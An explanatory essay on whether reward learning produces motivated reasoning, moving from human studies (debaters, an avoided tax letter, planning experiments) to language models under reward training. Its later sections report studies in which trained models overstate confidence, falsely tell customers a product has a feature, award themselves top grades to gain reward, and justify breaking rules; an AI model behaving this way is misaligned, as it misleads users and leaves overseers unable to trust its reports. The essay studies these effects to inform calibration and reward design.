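The learned-habit explanation fits the evidence on experience least well. Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed a gap of about 4 points in their factual beliefs, compared with 10 for the less experienced. Those who had done well at more tournaments showed a similar reduction. Experience made no significant difference to debaters' confidence in their side. If winning rewarded people for believing what they argued, experienced debaters should have been more biased than beginners, or at least no less.

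There are other possible explanations for this. Experienced debaters may know more facts, which leaves less room for wishful guesses. If believing one's own case barely improves the scores, there is also little reward to learn from. The most easily persuaded debaters may also give up early. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first tournament.

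## The unopened tax bill: how reward could train thought

Winning doesn't seem to have trained debaters to believe whatever they argued. But reward could act on the steps before a belief forms, such as whether a person looks at a piece of evidence or keeps thinking about it. This is the hypothesis of reinforced thinking, and unpaid taxes are its standard example.

### How the avoidance could build up

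Martin is self-employed and suspects he paid too little tax last year. A letter arrives from the tax office. He sees the envelope, thinks about the debt, opens the letter and reads a demand for money, which ruins his evening.

He could learn from this by temporal difference learning, in which each moment takes on some of the value of the moment after it:

new value = old value + learning rate × (pleasure or distress that follows + value of the next moment − old value)

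Suppose reading the demand counts as −10, the learning rate is 0.5, and the earlier moments all start at 0.

| After letter | Seeing the envelope | Thinking about the debt | Opening the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −1.3 | −5 | −8.8 |
| 4 | −3.1 | −6.9 | −9.4 |

With each letter, the distress comes one step earlier. When the fifth arrives, Martin begins to think about the debt, then happens to notice the football results. He expected −6.9 and got 0, a pleasant surprise of 6.9, so he becomes more likely to look away next time. Soon he looks away when he sees the envelope, before he thinks about the debt. He ends up reading about football without ever deciding to ignore his taxes.

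The habit also keeps itself going, because if the tax office cancelled the debt, Martin wouldn't open that letter either. Once he always escapes, nothing unpleasant follows the sight of an envelope, so its value climbs back towards 0. But the value he expects from opening one stays at −9.4, so he could feel quite calm about a pile of forty letters and still not open any.

According to LessWrong's *Aversion*, a writer called Roko introduced in 2010 the term "ugh field" for this kind of flinching, and Scott Alexander noted in 2011 that aversions discourage mental acts as well as physical ones.

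But avoidance alone doesn't give Martin a false belief. If he was 70% sure he owed money when he stopped reading, and he remembers why he stopped, he should still be at least 70% sure. To end up believing that all is well, he must also forget how selective he has been, or reason that the tax office would have phoned if the problem were serious. Those are failures of inference, and it's harder to show that reward trains them.

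### Why people still see lions

If reward can teach Martin not to look at a letter, why doesn't it teach people not to see other unpleasant things? In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander imagines someone who goes to lion country and gets mauled. They should learn not to go back. But recognizing a lion is also worse than they expected, since they have to run away and it ruins their day. If pleasure trained their visual cortex, they would learn not to recognize lions and would get eaten. So Alexander concludes that some brain systems, mainly those for perception, must not learn from this kind of reward.

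Belief can't be completely shielded from reward, because finding things out often takes action. Suppose you glimpse a big yellowish blob in the corner of your eye. Turning your head is a movement, which reward can train, but you do it to find out whether there is a lion. Alexander thinks most people would turn, yet many people in a similar position don't open their budgeting program. He guesses that thinking about taxes is only slightly open to reward, perhaps 5%. That is enough for Martin to learn not to check, but if it were 100%, he could train himself to believe that his taxes were done, and no letter would ever convince him otherwise.

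Reward could influence more choices in politics, because people choose which sources to read and how much attention to give them. Alexander adds that they choose how far to update on each awkward fact and whether to make excuses for it. Under this proposal, reward could train inference too.

Alexander suggests two reasons a brain might run such thinking on the wrong kind of system. Taxes and politics may be so new that brains handle them with a more or less random mixture of systems, or evolution may have put some of this thinking under the control of reward to keep people happy and conformist. The first suggestion fits badly with one of Alexander's own examples, the comfortable belief that one's wife isn't cheating, because people had reason to worry about infidelity long before taxes existed.

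Steven Byrnes's version in *Valence & Beliefs* doesn't depend on novelty. As with the empty wallet, the senses correct people's beliefs, while reward trains their decisions about where to look (engineers can also separate these two training signals in AI systems). Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. You can't believe it at will, but you can search for news of violent socialists, read the top 50 stories, and avoid thinking too hard about how you chose them. Your brain then learns the belief from what you read. Avoiding thoughts about how you chose the stories matters most, because someone who kept the search in mind would know that 50 such stories prove very little.

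### Searching for welcome reasons

Byrnes also describes how reward could affect reasoning when no new evidence comes in. He uses "valence" for the brain's running assessment of whether a thought is good or bad. People tend to keep thoughts with positive valence and drop those with negative valence. The valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts.

Suppose Martin looks for reasons why his debt might be small. He keeps the idea of a small debt in mind throughout, and it adds, say, +4 to every thought. If the effort of thinking subtracts 1, each thought comes to +3 and he carries on. If he looks for reasons why the debt might be large, that idea adds −4, each thought comes to −5, and he gives up at the first excuse. He might find five reasons for a small debt and one for a large one, and then weigh all six fairly. Byrnes thinks this is why companies often look for flaws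 in a plan by asking a separate "red team" whose members want to find them.

Experience can correct motivated beliefs when mistakes hurt quickly. Most people don't fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong, but someone who is wrong about politics rarely suffers for it personally. This pattern fits the idea that reward trains thought, but it would also appear if people were born preferring pleasant beliefs and experience corrected them.

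In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, John Wentworth explains motivated reasoning with two systems for evaluating plans. The older, short-term planner looks for whatever will feel good soon. The newer planner considers the long term, including reputation and what other people have said is right. In his model, the short-term planner still tries outputs until something feels good, but some of those outputs now go to the long-term planner. If the long-term planner proposes "open the letter tonight," the short-term planner produces alternatives until it finds one that the rest of the mind accepts, perhaps "I'll do it properly at the weekend, when I have all the paperwork."

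This explains why excuses sound reasonable, since unreasonable ones are rejected. One reader objected that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket even though doing so has no obvious short-term benefit, unless the belief itself is pleasant. Wentworth's model also doesn't require Martin to have learned anything from past rewards, because he could find the excuse by searching from scratch each time.

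Seth Herd, who used to study the brain basis of cognitive biases, emphasizes learning more. His *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026) describes motivated reasoning as a miniature ugh field around any argument that might disprove a valued belief. Accepting the argument would mean admitting an embarrassing mistake and rethinking everything connected with the belief, so people turn away before consciously confronting it. Being right is usually rewarding too, and the brain mixes the two predictions of reward.

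The proposed mechanism is a set of loops between the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. These loops help select movements, and Herd thinks evolution adapted them to select thoughts too. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* describes a computational model in which the loops also control what a person holds in working memory. In the model, complex decisions take several rounds, and proposed actions are distinct from predicted outcomes. This makes it plausible that reward trains thought, though a brain could use the same loops to select movements and thoughts without learning to deceive itself.

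These writers disagree about what evolution contributed. Wentworth thinks motivated reasoning is a harmful side effect of long-term planning, which is too recent for evolution to have removed its faults. If so, most other animals shouldn't do it. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether dogs or mice do, and that any mind that searches for good-seeming thoughts will learn to avoid bad ones. On that view, the bias needs no special evolutionary explanation, any more than people's inability to fly does.

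In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander makes a related point against explanations like Trivers's. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, most of which do basic jobs in cells, so it's hard for genes to specify a whole new way of handling information. Reward learning already exists and could produce self-deception without further genetic instructions. This is a reasonable argument for preferring the simpler theory, but genes wouldn't have to specify much to make bad news count for slightly less.

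### Would a good learner open the letter?

A reader called Gabriel, who trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, objected to Alexander's account of learning. According to Gabriel, the brain "trains on magnitude and acts on sign". It learns about anything that matters, good or bad, and then uses that knowledge to move towards the better option. That's why people remember terrible events so well. A lion matters a great deal, so a brain like this would learn to recognize lions without needing a shield.

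But the brain Gabriel describes would still produce motivated reasoning. Gabriel suggests that thoughts compete for attention according to their probability of being right multiplied by their value if right. If Martin gives "this letter is routine" a 30% chance and a value of 10, it scores 3. "I owe thousands and should arrange to pay" might have a 70% chance and a value of 2, so it would score 1.4. This is close to Rigoli's model, in which people adopt the belief with the highest expected value. So Martin could have learned exactly how bad the letter is and still think mostly about the pleasant possibility.

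Other readers argued that Alexander's learner is too short-sighted. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, but being eaten is worse, so a learner that maximizes total reward should want to see it. For the same reason, Martin should open the letter. Suppose opening it tonight has a reward of −10, and leaving it unopened leads to a penalty with a reward of −30 in six months. If each month of delay reduces the weight he gives to an outcome by 10%, the penalty counts as about −16 today, so he should open the letter. If each month reduces it by 20%, the penalty counts as only about −8, so he leaves the letter unopened.

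Alexander replies with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. A green arrow makes him feel rich and a red one makes him feel poor. He never starts seeing red arrows as green, even though misreading them would have no bad consequences for him, so long-run reward can't be what keeps his perception accurate. Alexander adds that ordinary behaviour is much less reliable than this kind of perception, since dieters often eat brownies.

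The arrow is a good argument for some kind of shield, at least where the image is clear. The experiments with briefly flashed patterns suggest that wishes affect judgment when the image is unclear. But the arrow doesn't show that reward trained Martin's avoidance. Another reader, Fox, suggested that people like Martin may be learning perfectly well from a bad signal, because the pain of opening the letter really does outweigh the benefit they expect.

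There can also be sensible reasons not to look. One reader pointed out that avoiding eye contact may spare you a neighbour's lecture, although ignoring a lion won't help you escape it. Until Martin reads the letter, he can truthfully say he doesn't know what is in it.

### Distress that holds attention

Pain often holds people's attention, but if the theory is right, they should drop unpleasant thoughts. It's very hard to ignore an itch, and a parent whose child is late home may imagine one disaster after another.

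Byrnes accepts this as a counterexample to the rule about valence, and attributes it to involuntary attention. An itch, for example, may act on attention through the brainstem without involving the main reward system. Involuntary attention then limits which thoughts are possible, so when the parent drops one horrible idea, the next is also about the missing child. Byrnes also suggests that part of the visual system has its own reward signal, which responds to anything scary or exciting, so spotting a lion would be rewarded there.

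On this account, Martin might lie awake worrying about his debt and still not open the letter, because anxiety controls what he thinks about at night while the main reward system controls what he does with the envelope. That's a believable description of many people. But if the theory can explain both avoiding a thought and being unable to stop thinking it, it needs a way to predict which will happen.

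People who check things constantly pose a similar problem. One reader suggested that evolution made "there might be a lion" even scarier than "there is a lion", so that looking brings relief. Martin will open the letter if wondering about the debt feels like −6 and knowing about it feels like −5, but not if wondering feels like only −2. Researchers could ask people to rate both feelings beforehand and see whether the ratings predict who looks.

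### Evidence about avoiding information and cutting thought short

People prefer agreeable information on average. Herd cites a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, in which people had nearly twice the odds of choosing material that supported their views as material that opposed them (an odds ratio of 1.92). Eil and Rao's participants avoided further news after hearing something bad about themselves, and most people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid the test. Reinforced thinking predicts this behaviour, but these studies don't show that people learned it through reward. None of them varied what people had been rewarded for, and people may choose agreeable articles because they trust the sources more.

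People sometimes examine unwelcome arguments closely instead of looking away. Herd also describes a 2006 study by Taber and Lodge, in which the people with the strongest opinions and most knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer on political arguments they disagreed with. They spent most of the extra time finding fault. Byrnes's account of brainstorming can explain this in a way that simple flinching can't, because "and so this argument fails" is a pleasant conclusion to search for.

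A well-known puzzle tests reasoning more directly. People see four cards and must work out which to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel on the front has an odd number on the back". Most turn over the vowel, but only about a quarter turn over the even number, which could also prove the rule wrong. According to Herd, in a 2002 experiment by Dawson and colleagues, about half of the participants looked for disproof correctly when the rule implied that they might die early, compared with about 15% otherwise. All the cards were in view, so wanting the rule to be false seems to have improved their reasoning. But the threat was new to them that day, so the result doesn't show that past rewards had trained them to reason this way.

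In *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood*, Dayan and Huys (2008) built a formal model in which thoughts are actions that lead from one mental state to another. The model has 800 internal states and 200 outcomes, with good and bad outcomes equally common. A train of thought always continues from a state with a positive value, but it may stop at a negative state and restart elsewhere. In the main simulation, the chance of continuing from a state worth −0.1 is about 14%.

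After 20,000 trains of thought, the simulated mind was too optimistic. All the states started with a value of 0, and the mind visited the bad ones too rarely to learn how bad they were. When Dayan and Huys then weakened the tendency to stop, bad outcomes came as much larger shocks, an effect they connect with depression. In this model the mind learns the false values, but the tendency to stop is a built-in reflex, so a mind can learn optimism without reward having trained it to stop.

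*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people really plan this way. Its 46 participants planned two to eight moves between six boxes on a screen, winning or losing points with each move. The best route sometimes included a large loss followed by a larger gain. For example, one route might lose 70 points and then win 140, while another loses 20 and then wins 20. The first is better by 70 points, but someone who stops thinking at the loss of 70 will choose the second.

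People often planned as if they had stopped there. In the best-fitting model, 40 of the 46 were more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss than at other points. They also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but this didn't explain the stopping. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* later replicated the main result and found no difference between depressed and healthy participants.

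This helps answer the objection that a far-sighted learner would open the letter. For Martin, opening it is unpleasant, and the phone call, payment plan and some relief come only afterwards. If he stops imagining the future at the unpleasant step, he never imagines the relief.

But the experiment is evidence against fast reward learning. Huys and colleagues varied the size of the large loss between groups, so that stopping early lost points for some groups but not for one. If people had been learning from reward during the session, those who lost points by stopping early should have done it less, but the tendency didn't differ significantly between groups. Huys and colleagues conclude that large losses trigger early stopping as a reflex. A habit from earlier in life might also persist through a 90-minute session, so the result doesn't settle where the tendency came from.

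### An experiment on inference

To show that reward had trained an act of inference, researchers would have to give all participants the same evidence, make sure they took it in, and randomly vary which inference each person had been rewarded for. Bolte and Fan's task, in which a second report might just repeat the first, could be adapted for this.

Suppose each original report is correct 75% of the time, and there is an even chance that the second is a copy of the first. A participant who starts out 50% sure of good news receives two reports of bad news. Her estimate should fall to 25% if she treats the second as a copy, or to 10% if she treats it as independent. The correct estimate, which allows for both possibilities, is about 19%.

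For several weeks, participants would practise with reports about whether they had won small prizes. One group would get a bonus whenever they dismissed a second report of bad news as a copy of the first, another whenever they accepted it as independent, and a third at random. Everyone would know that the bonus did not depend on whether the report was really a copy, and would find out after each trial whether it was. Otherwise the first group might reasonably conclude that bad news is often copied.

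The test would use a new subject, such as the participants' own scores on a memory test. The researchers would pay them only for accuracy, with no bonus for dismissing anything. Participants would type out both reports before answering, and the reports would stay on the screen. The researchers would ask only for the probability of a good score, so that nobody could repeat the answer that used to earn a bonus.

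If the first group's answers leaned towards 25% and the second group's towards 10%, reward would have changed how people reason from evidence they had all read. An inborn bias couldn't explain why the groups moved in opposite directions. The researchers could then make the second report optional. If the groups had given the same answers but the first group now skipped the second report more often after bad news, reward would have trained their attention but not their reasoning.

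## Language models rewarded for their own judgments

Experimenters don't control all the rewards a person has had since birth, so most experiments on people don't establish where a bias came from. But engineers choose a language model's rewards, so they can train two copies of the same model with different rewards, then compare their outputs and, to some extent, their internal workings.

### What each kind of training strengthens

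In pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next word in a text. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next word. Suppose people who write "My new restaurant will be a" continue with "success" 90% of the time and "failure" 10% of the time. The model's average loss is lowest when it gives "success" a probability of 90%, even if half of all new restaurants close. So pretraining favours accurate predictions of what people write, even when it is wishful. The model also has to predict business statistics, so it may learn the true closure rate too.

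In reward training, the model writes a response y to a prompt x, and the training program gives the response a reward R. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y, its average reward is the sum of π(y|x) × R over all possible responses. The gradient of this sum is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the average reward fastest:

E[R ∇ log π(y|x)]

Here E means the average over responses that the model writes, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes the response y more likely. (The formula follows from ∇π = π ∇ log π.) The update therefore weights each response's direction by its reward. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces this as the policy gradient. Engineers often subtract the average reward first, which makes training steadier. If the average is 0.5, a response with a reward of 0.7 then becomes more likely and one with a reward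 of 0.3 becomes less likely, much as a prediction error depends on the difference between actual and expected reward.

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its words. The reward therefore acts on all the words together, and on every computation inside the network that helped produce them. If a model writes five sentences of reasoning before a correct answer, and one of them is wrong, training strengthens the wrong sentence too. Over many responses, the increases and decreases cancel out for steps that don't affect the reward, while steps that help earn it grow stronger, whether or not they are true. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that when models later received written rules that conflicted with their reward training, they produced self-serving justifications for breaking the rules.

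### When a model is 60% sure

Suppose a model writes a program, thinks it has a 60% chance of working, and must state its confidence, q. Suppose also that graders accept programs more often when the model states more confidence, so the chance of acceptance is 0.3 + 0.6q. If the model's reward equals that chance, it gets 0.66 for stating 60% and 0.90 for stating 100%. The reward rises with q, so the model learns to state 100%.

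In training from human feedback, the grader is usually a second language model that engineers have trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. If people prefer confident or flattering answers, that preference becomes part of the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how such training can make a model agree with its users more than it did before.

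A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate. One such rule gives a reward of 1 − (q − outcome)², where q is the probability the model assigns to the program working, and the outcome is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the program has a 60% chance of working. A model that outputs 60% gets 0.84 if the program works and 0.64 if it fails, which averages 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. If it outputs 100%, it gets 1 or 0, which averages 0.60.

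| Stated confidence | Average reward from the grader | Average reward from the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If p is the true chance of success, the slope of the average score with respect to q is 2(p − q), so training moves q toward p.

Under this rule, a model could get a perfect score of 1 by writing a program that is certain to fail and stating a 0% chance of success. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes this loophole by giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracting (q − outcome)² in both cases. A model that states its true chance of success, p, then scores p² on average. It would average 0.36 for a program with a 60% chance of working, and 0 for one written to fail.

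They trained one copy of the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5 with this reward and another with a reward for correctness alone. The questions required several facts, and the researchers had removed some of the paragraphs containing them. The two copies were right about equally often, 62% and 63% of the time. But the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 for the first copy and 0.37 for the second, as expected from a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence.

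The model was already overconfident before any reward training, when it was right 40% of the time and the gap was 0.53. On six other sets of questions, though, the correctness reward widened the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while the combined reward narrowed it to 0.21.

A correctness reward can also affect how consistently a model gives an answer. If the evidence favours answer A over answer B by 60 to 40, and the model picks A with probability a, its average reward is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a). This is highest when a is 1, so the model learns to answer A every time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that the model also learns to guess when it is unsure, because only a guess has a chance of being rewarded. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes one fix, which is to subtract from each reward the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. The average reward is then 0.6 − a for picking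 A and a − 0.6 for picking B, so training settles at a = 0.6. On average, this reward follows the gradient of the scoring rule above, but it acts on the model's own probabilities instead of a number it writes down.

### Does the belief change, or only the report?

A model that has learned to state 100% may still have the 60% somewhere inside it, and Damani and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happens. After they trained a model for correctness alone, its stated confidence was no better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It scored 0.50 on a measure of how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The probability that the model had given to the words of its answer scored 0.72 on the same measure.

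Other researchers have found larger gaps. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a small model shown very dark pictures was right 22% of the time but stated an average confidence of 87%. Its internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.82 to 0.99 across the conditions tested. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for simple programs that read a model's internal activity, on questions where its stated confidence was close to useless. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of components that respond to the model's chosen answer, largely regardless of whether it is right. Reward training may have strengthened these components, but the experiments can't show this because they covered only models that had already had further training.

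In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3-8b before and after training on human feedback. The model played a shopping assistant. A customer wanted some feature, and the model had private information showing whether the cheapest product had it, except in cases where that information was missing. Before the training, the model claimed that the product had the feature in 12% of cases where it didn't and 21% of cases where the information was missing. Afterwards, it did so in 68% and 85% of cases. Its customer satisfaction ratings went up.

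To find out what the model believed, the researchers asked it the question in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it gave each answer. The model's claims now matched these probabilities less closely, but the probabilities themselves hadn't become much less accurate. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about it. That would make it dishonest rather than self-deceived. However, a multiple-choice test is quite unlike a conversation with a customer, and this method wouldn't detect whether training had changed what the model computes during a sale but not its test answers.

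Some training changes more than what a model says. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used a truth probe, a simple program that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the activity they cause inside a model. Its scores were scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. A large Llama model trained on 300 examples of a historical figure's conversation played Darwin and others convincingly, but the scores for those figures' false beliefs rose by only 0.05. Training that makes a model broadly malicious raised the scores for false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. That model also stood by false claims 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% for the role-players.

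Neither model learned through the kind of reward described above, so this shows that training *can* shift a model's internal representation of what is true, but not that reward usually does. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that a probe may measure something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than belief itself.

Belief and report are also harder to separate in a model than in a salesman, because a model's words become part of the text it reads next. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave a model the records of intensive-care patients and asked how likely each was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. They also included a previous estimate, presented as the model's own, which they had set between 10% and 90%. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points,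 although the patient's data hadn't changed. So a model that has learned to exaggerate may later treat its own exaggeration as evidence, a little like the students who copied their answers and then expected to do well without the key.

### Models that grade themselves

In self-rewarding reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the model's own judgments, not from outside as in the cases so far. Engineers like this method because they don't need anyone to provide correct answers.

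Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the crudest form of self-reward. Two small models did a task and then graded their own work from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward depended on the real quality of the work. The best policy in the first condition is to write anything and award it a 1, and this is roughly what happened when the models summarized news articles. The reward rose to about 0.95, while quality stayed at about 0.05, compared with a quality of about 0.20 for a model with an outside grader.

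Models graded their own summaries 0.92 above measured quality when the grades counted as the reward, and 0.55 above it when they didn't. The 0.55 gap may not reflect overconfidence, because quality was measured by word overlap with a reference summary, and decent summaries score low on that measure. The difference between the conditions is more informative, since both used the same models and instructions. But nobody checked whether the models "believed" their grades, and a grade is little more than a report.

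Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler method that people use in practice, in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns a reward if it agrees with the majority. For example, a model might answer a sum ten times, giving 42 six times, 40 three times and 7 once. The correct answer is 40, but each 42 earns a reward of 1 and the other answers earn nothing. Training therefore makes 42 more likely, and the model may give it eight times out of ten the next time.

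Tan and colleagues defined three measures of what goes wrong.

- Reward noise is the average difference between the reward an answer gets and the reward it deserves. In the example, nine of the ten rewards are wrong, so the noise is 0.9. A softer rule pays each answer the share of votes it got, so 42 earns 0.6 and 40 earns 0.3, and the noise falls to 0.58.
- Self-feedback bias is 1 minus the average difference between the actual reward and the one the model's own votes would have given. It equals 1 when the model is its only judge.
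- Symmetry bias compares undeserved rewards with missing ones. If a model is right 80% of the time and errors strike at random, there should be four missing rewards for every undeserved one. A lower ratio means that the errors lean towards over-rewarding.

Researchers trained a small Qwen model on 375,000 arithmetic problems. The method helped at first because the majority is often right, and accuracy rose from 41.5% to 57.4%. As training went on, the noise built up, the errors shifted towards over-rewarding, and accuracy stopped improving. A copy trained with verified answers reached 93.2%.

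Before training, at least one of the model's 16 attempts was right on 89% of the test problems. Afterwards this was true of only 60%, barely more than its average accuracy, so it must have been giving nearly the same answer to a problem every time. On about three problems in ten, it had gone from sometimes finding the right answer to practically never finding it. Here the reward changed the answers themselves, not just a number attached to them. The right answers might still be recoverable from the model's internal states, but Tan and colleagues didn't check.

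To see which reward errors were most harmful, the researchers used the true answers to correct some of the rewards during training. With no corrections, final accuracy was 57.6%. Correcting 10% of the undeserved rewards raised it to 66.6%, correcting half raised it to 83.1%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%. Correcting all the missing rewards instead raised it to 74.8%. This difference may have arisen because there were more undeserved rewards to correct, but a separate experiment that held the total noise constant also found over-rewarding more harmful, since undeserved rewards train the model in the wrong direction while missing ones slow its learning.

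The engineers' remedy is to train several copies of the model on different problems and have them vote on answers. The reward depends mainly on the majority answer when the copies are confident and on vote shares when they aren't, and doubtful majority answers count for less. The engineers then merge the copies into one model. On six sets of competition problems, a larger model scored 25.7% before training and 37.5% after training with this method, compared with 35.3% for the best other self-rewarding method and 38.9% for training with verified answers.

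The arithmetic results are weaker. Even with four copies, accuracy reached only 71.5%, about a third of the way from the best other self-rewarding method (60.4%) to the accuracy with verified answers. The copies all start from the same model, so they presumably share many of its mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the copies make.

### Agreement in place of comfort

A self-rewarded model and a person with belief-based utility both gain from a belief whether or not it's true, but the model has even less to hold it back. In the simplified formula for Ruth, who might carry the Huntington's gene, a learner who feels only a fraction f of the harm from her mistakes settles on a distortion of a ÷ (2fc). When a model is the only judge of its own answers, its reward includes none of the harm from wrong ones, so f is zero and nothing stops the distortion from growing until the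 model is certain.

But the reward favours different beliefs in people and in language models. Ruth would like to be healthy. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) builds such preferences into simulated agents, which also treat good news and bad news differently. A model doing arithmetic has no such preference for one answer over another. Majority voting rewards whichever answer the model already gives most often, so it looks more like the confirmation bias that Palminteri and colleagues found than like wishful thinking.

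Africa and Ting's models that grade themselves are closer to Ruth's case, because the same flattering answer always earns them the most reward. But neither model is a clear case of self-deception. The one that seems to flatter itself may not believe what it says, and the one whose answers really change isn't flattering itself.

### Good news and bad news in a prompt

A model can also learn from the text it is reading, without any change to its weights. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, turned Lefebvre's two-symbol task into a written game about slot machines and had Claude 1.3, a long-superseded model, play it 50 times. When they fitted its choices with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, the rates were 0.87 and 0.10. A learner with these rates would come to expect a machine that pays 25% of the time to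 pay about 74% of the time.

The pattern depended on who was choosing. When the text also showed what the other machine would have paid, Claude seemed to learn more from that machine's losses than from its wins. When the text described "someone else" playing, Claude gave good and bad surprises equal weight. Chambon's human participants had shown the same pattern. In *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), six of seven well-known models also had a strong optimism bias on this task.

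Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on such games, rewarding them only for their winnings. These networks played better than either people or Claude and showed the same asymmetries, which Schubert and colleagues take as a sign that the bias may be rational. But the asymmetry could instead come from the fitting, for the networks and perhaps for Claude as well. Networks trained this way learn to play almost as a perfect Bayesian would, and Godara showed that perfect Bayesians look biased when researchers fit them with models whose learning rates can't fall over time.

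Zeng and Zhang found an asymmetry in the opposite direction. They altered the breathing measurements in 4,545 patient records to make each patient look better or worse by matched amounts, then compared the model's new estimates with its old ones.

| Strength of the new evidence | Rise in estimated risk when worse | Fall in estimated risk when better |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points |
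| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points |

Bayes' rule requires some of this asymmetry. If a patient's risk is 30%, evidence that multiplies the odds by four raises it by 33 points, while evidence that divides them by four lowers it by only 20. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, which here is 70 points up or 30 points down. After this adjustment, the asymmetry reversed slightly for subtle evidence but remained for moderate and strong evidence.

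This correction isn't quite Bayesian either. It turns the 33 and 20 points into 0.47 and 0.68, so an even-handed Bayesian would seem to favour good news about low-risk patients. But the model's tilt towards bad news was largest for the patients with the lowest previous estimates, so the correction can't have produced it. Matched changes in the measurements may not be equally informative, though, so some of the asymmetry could be sound medical judgment. When a patient's oxygen level is already normal, a doctor learns very little from a further rise, while a fall of the same size may be an emergency.

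Models don't always favour their own opinions either. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), a model updated 2.58 times as much as a Bayesian would after advice that contradicted its answer, but only 1.1 times as much after advice that agreed with it. However, seeing its own earlier answer made the model more confident. It's hard to explain all these results with a single preference.

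### Copying people

The simplest rival explanation is that models imitate human writing. People write hopefully about their plans and cautiously about sick patients, and a model that predicts their writing well will do the same. Its training data may also include Lefebvre's paper. If a model copied a human-like bias from such text, the bias is no evidence that reward produces such biases.

One way to test this is to compare models that have had only pretraining with versions that have had further training. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the chance that a plan would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. They classed 14 of 16 finished models as optimistic and two, both from Anthropic, as pessimistic. In 11 before-and-after pairs, further training changed the OptimismBench score in different directions depending on the model family, raising it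 in all four Llama pairs and lowering it in all five Qwen pairs.

But their score is the sum of the two answers minus 100. A model scores +15 whether it gives success 70% and failure 45% or success 45% and failure 70%. A high score therefore shows that a model overestimates the probability of whatever outcome it is asked about, which needn't be optimism. The comparison shows that pretraining alone doesn't determine how a model answers such questions. But the later training usually also includes imitating example answers that engineers have selected, so the comparison can't show that reward made the difference.

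*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) raises a similar problem with counting how often a model gives in to a user. A model may give in because the user's claim moved it a long way or because it held its original answer weakly. Later training changes how strongly the model holds its answer far more than how far the user's claim moves it.

Imitation explains least where researchers varied only the reward. Africa and Ting's self-grading models had been trained on the same text whether or not their grades counted, and Tan's model had been trained on the same text before and after it stopped finding the right answers. Schubert's small networks had not been trained on any text. Imitation may still explain some of the initial overconfidence, because people who write down an answer seldom add that they are unsure of it. Damani's model overstated its accuracy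 by about 53 points before it received any reward in the experiment.

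## What the cases share, and which process gradient training resembles

Of the eight cases, only the language models give clear evidence that reward produced a distortion, because they are the only case in which researchers could train copies of the same learner with different rewards.

| Case | Distortion | Reward | Evidence that it was learned | Hypothesis that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
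| Risk of illness and accident | Too little change after bad news | Comfort only | None | Biased learning rule or reinforced thinking |
| Two symbols | Too high a value for the chosen symbol | Money after each choice | Yes for the false value, no for the unequal learning rates | Biased learning rule |
| News about intelligence | Too high a rank, and fading memory of bad news | Pride | None | Belief-based utility |
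| Huntington's disease | Too low a risk among people with clear signs | Relief from dread | None | Belief-based utility |
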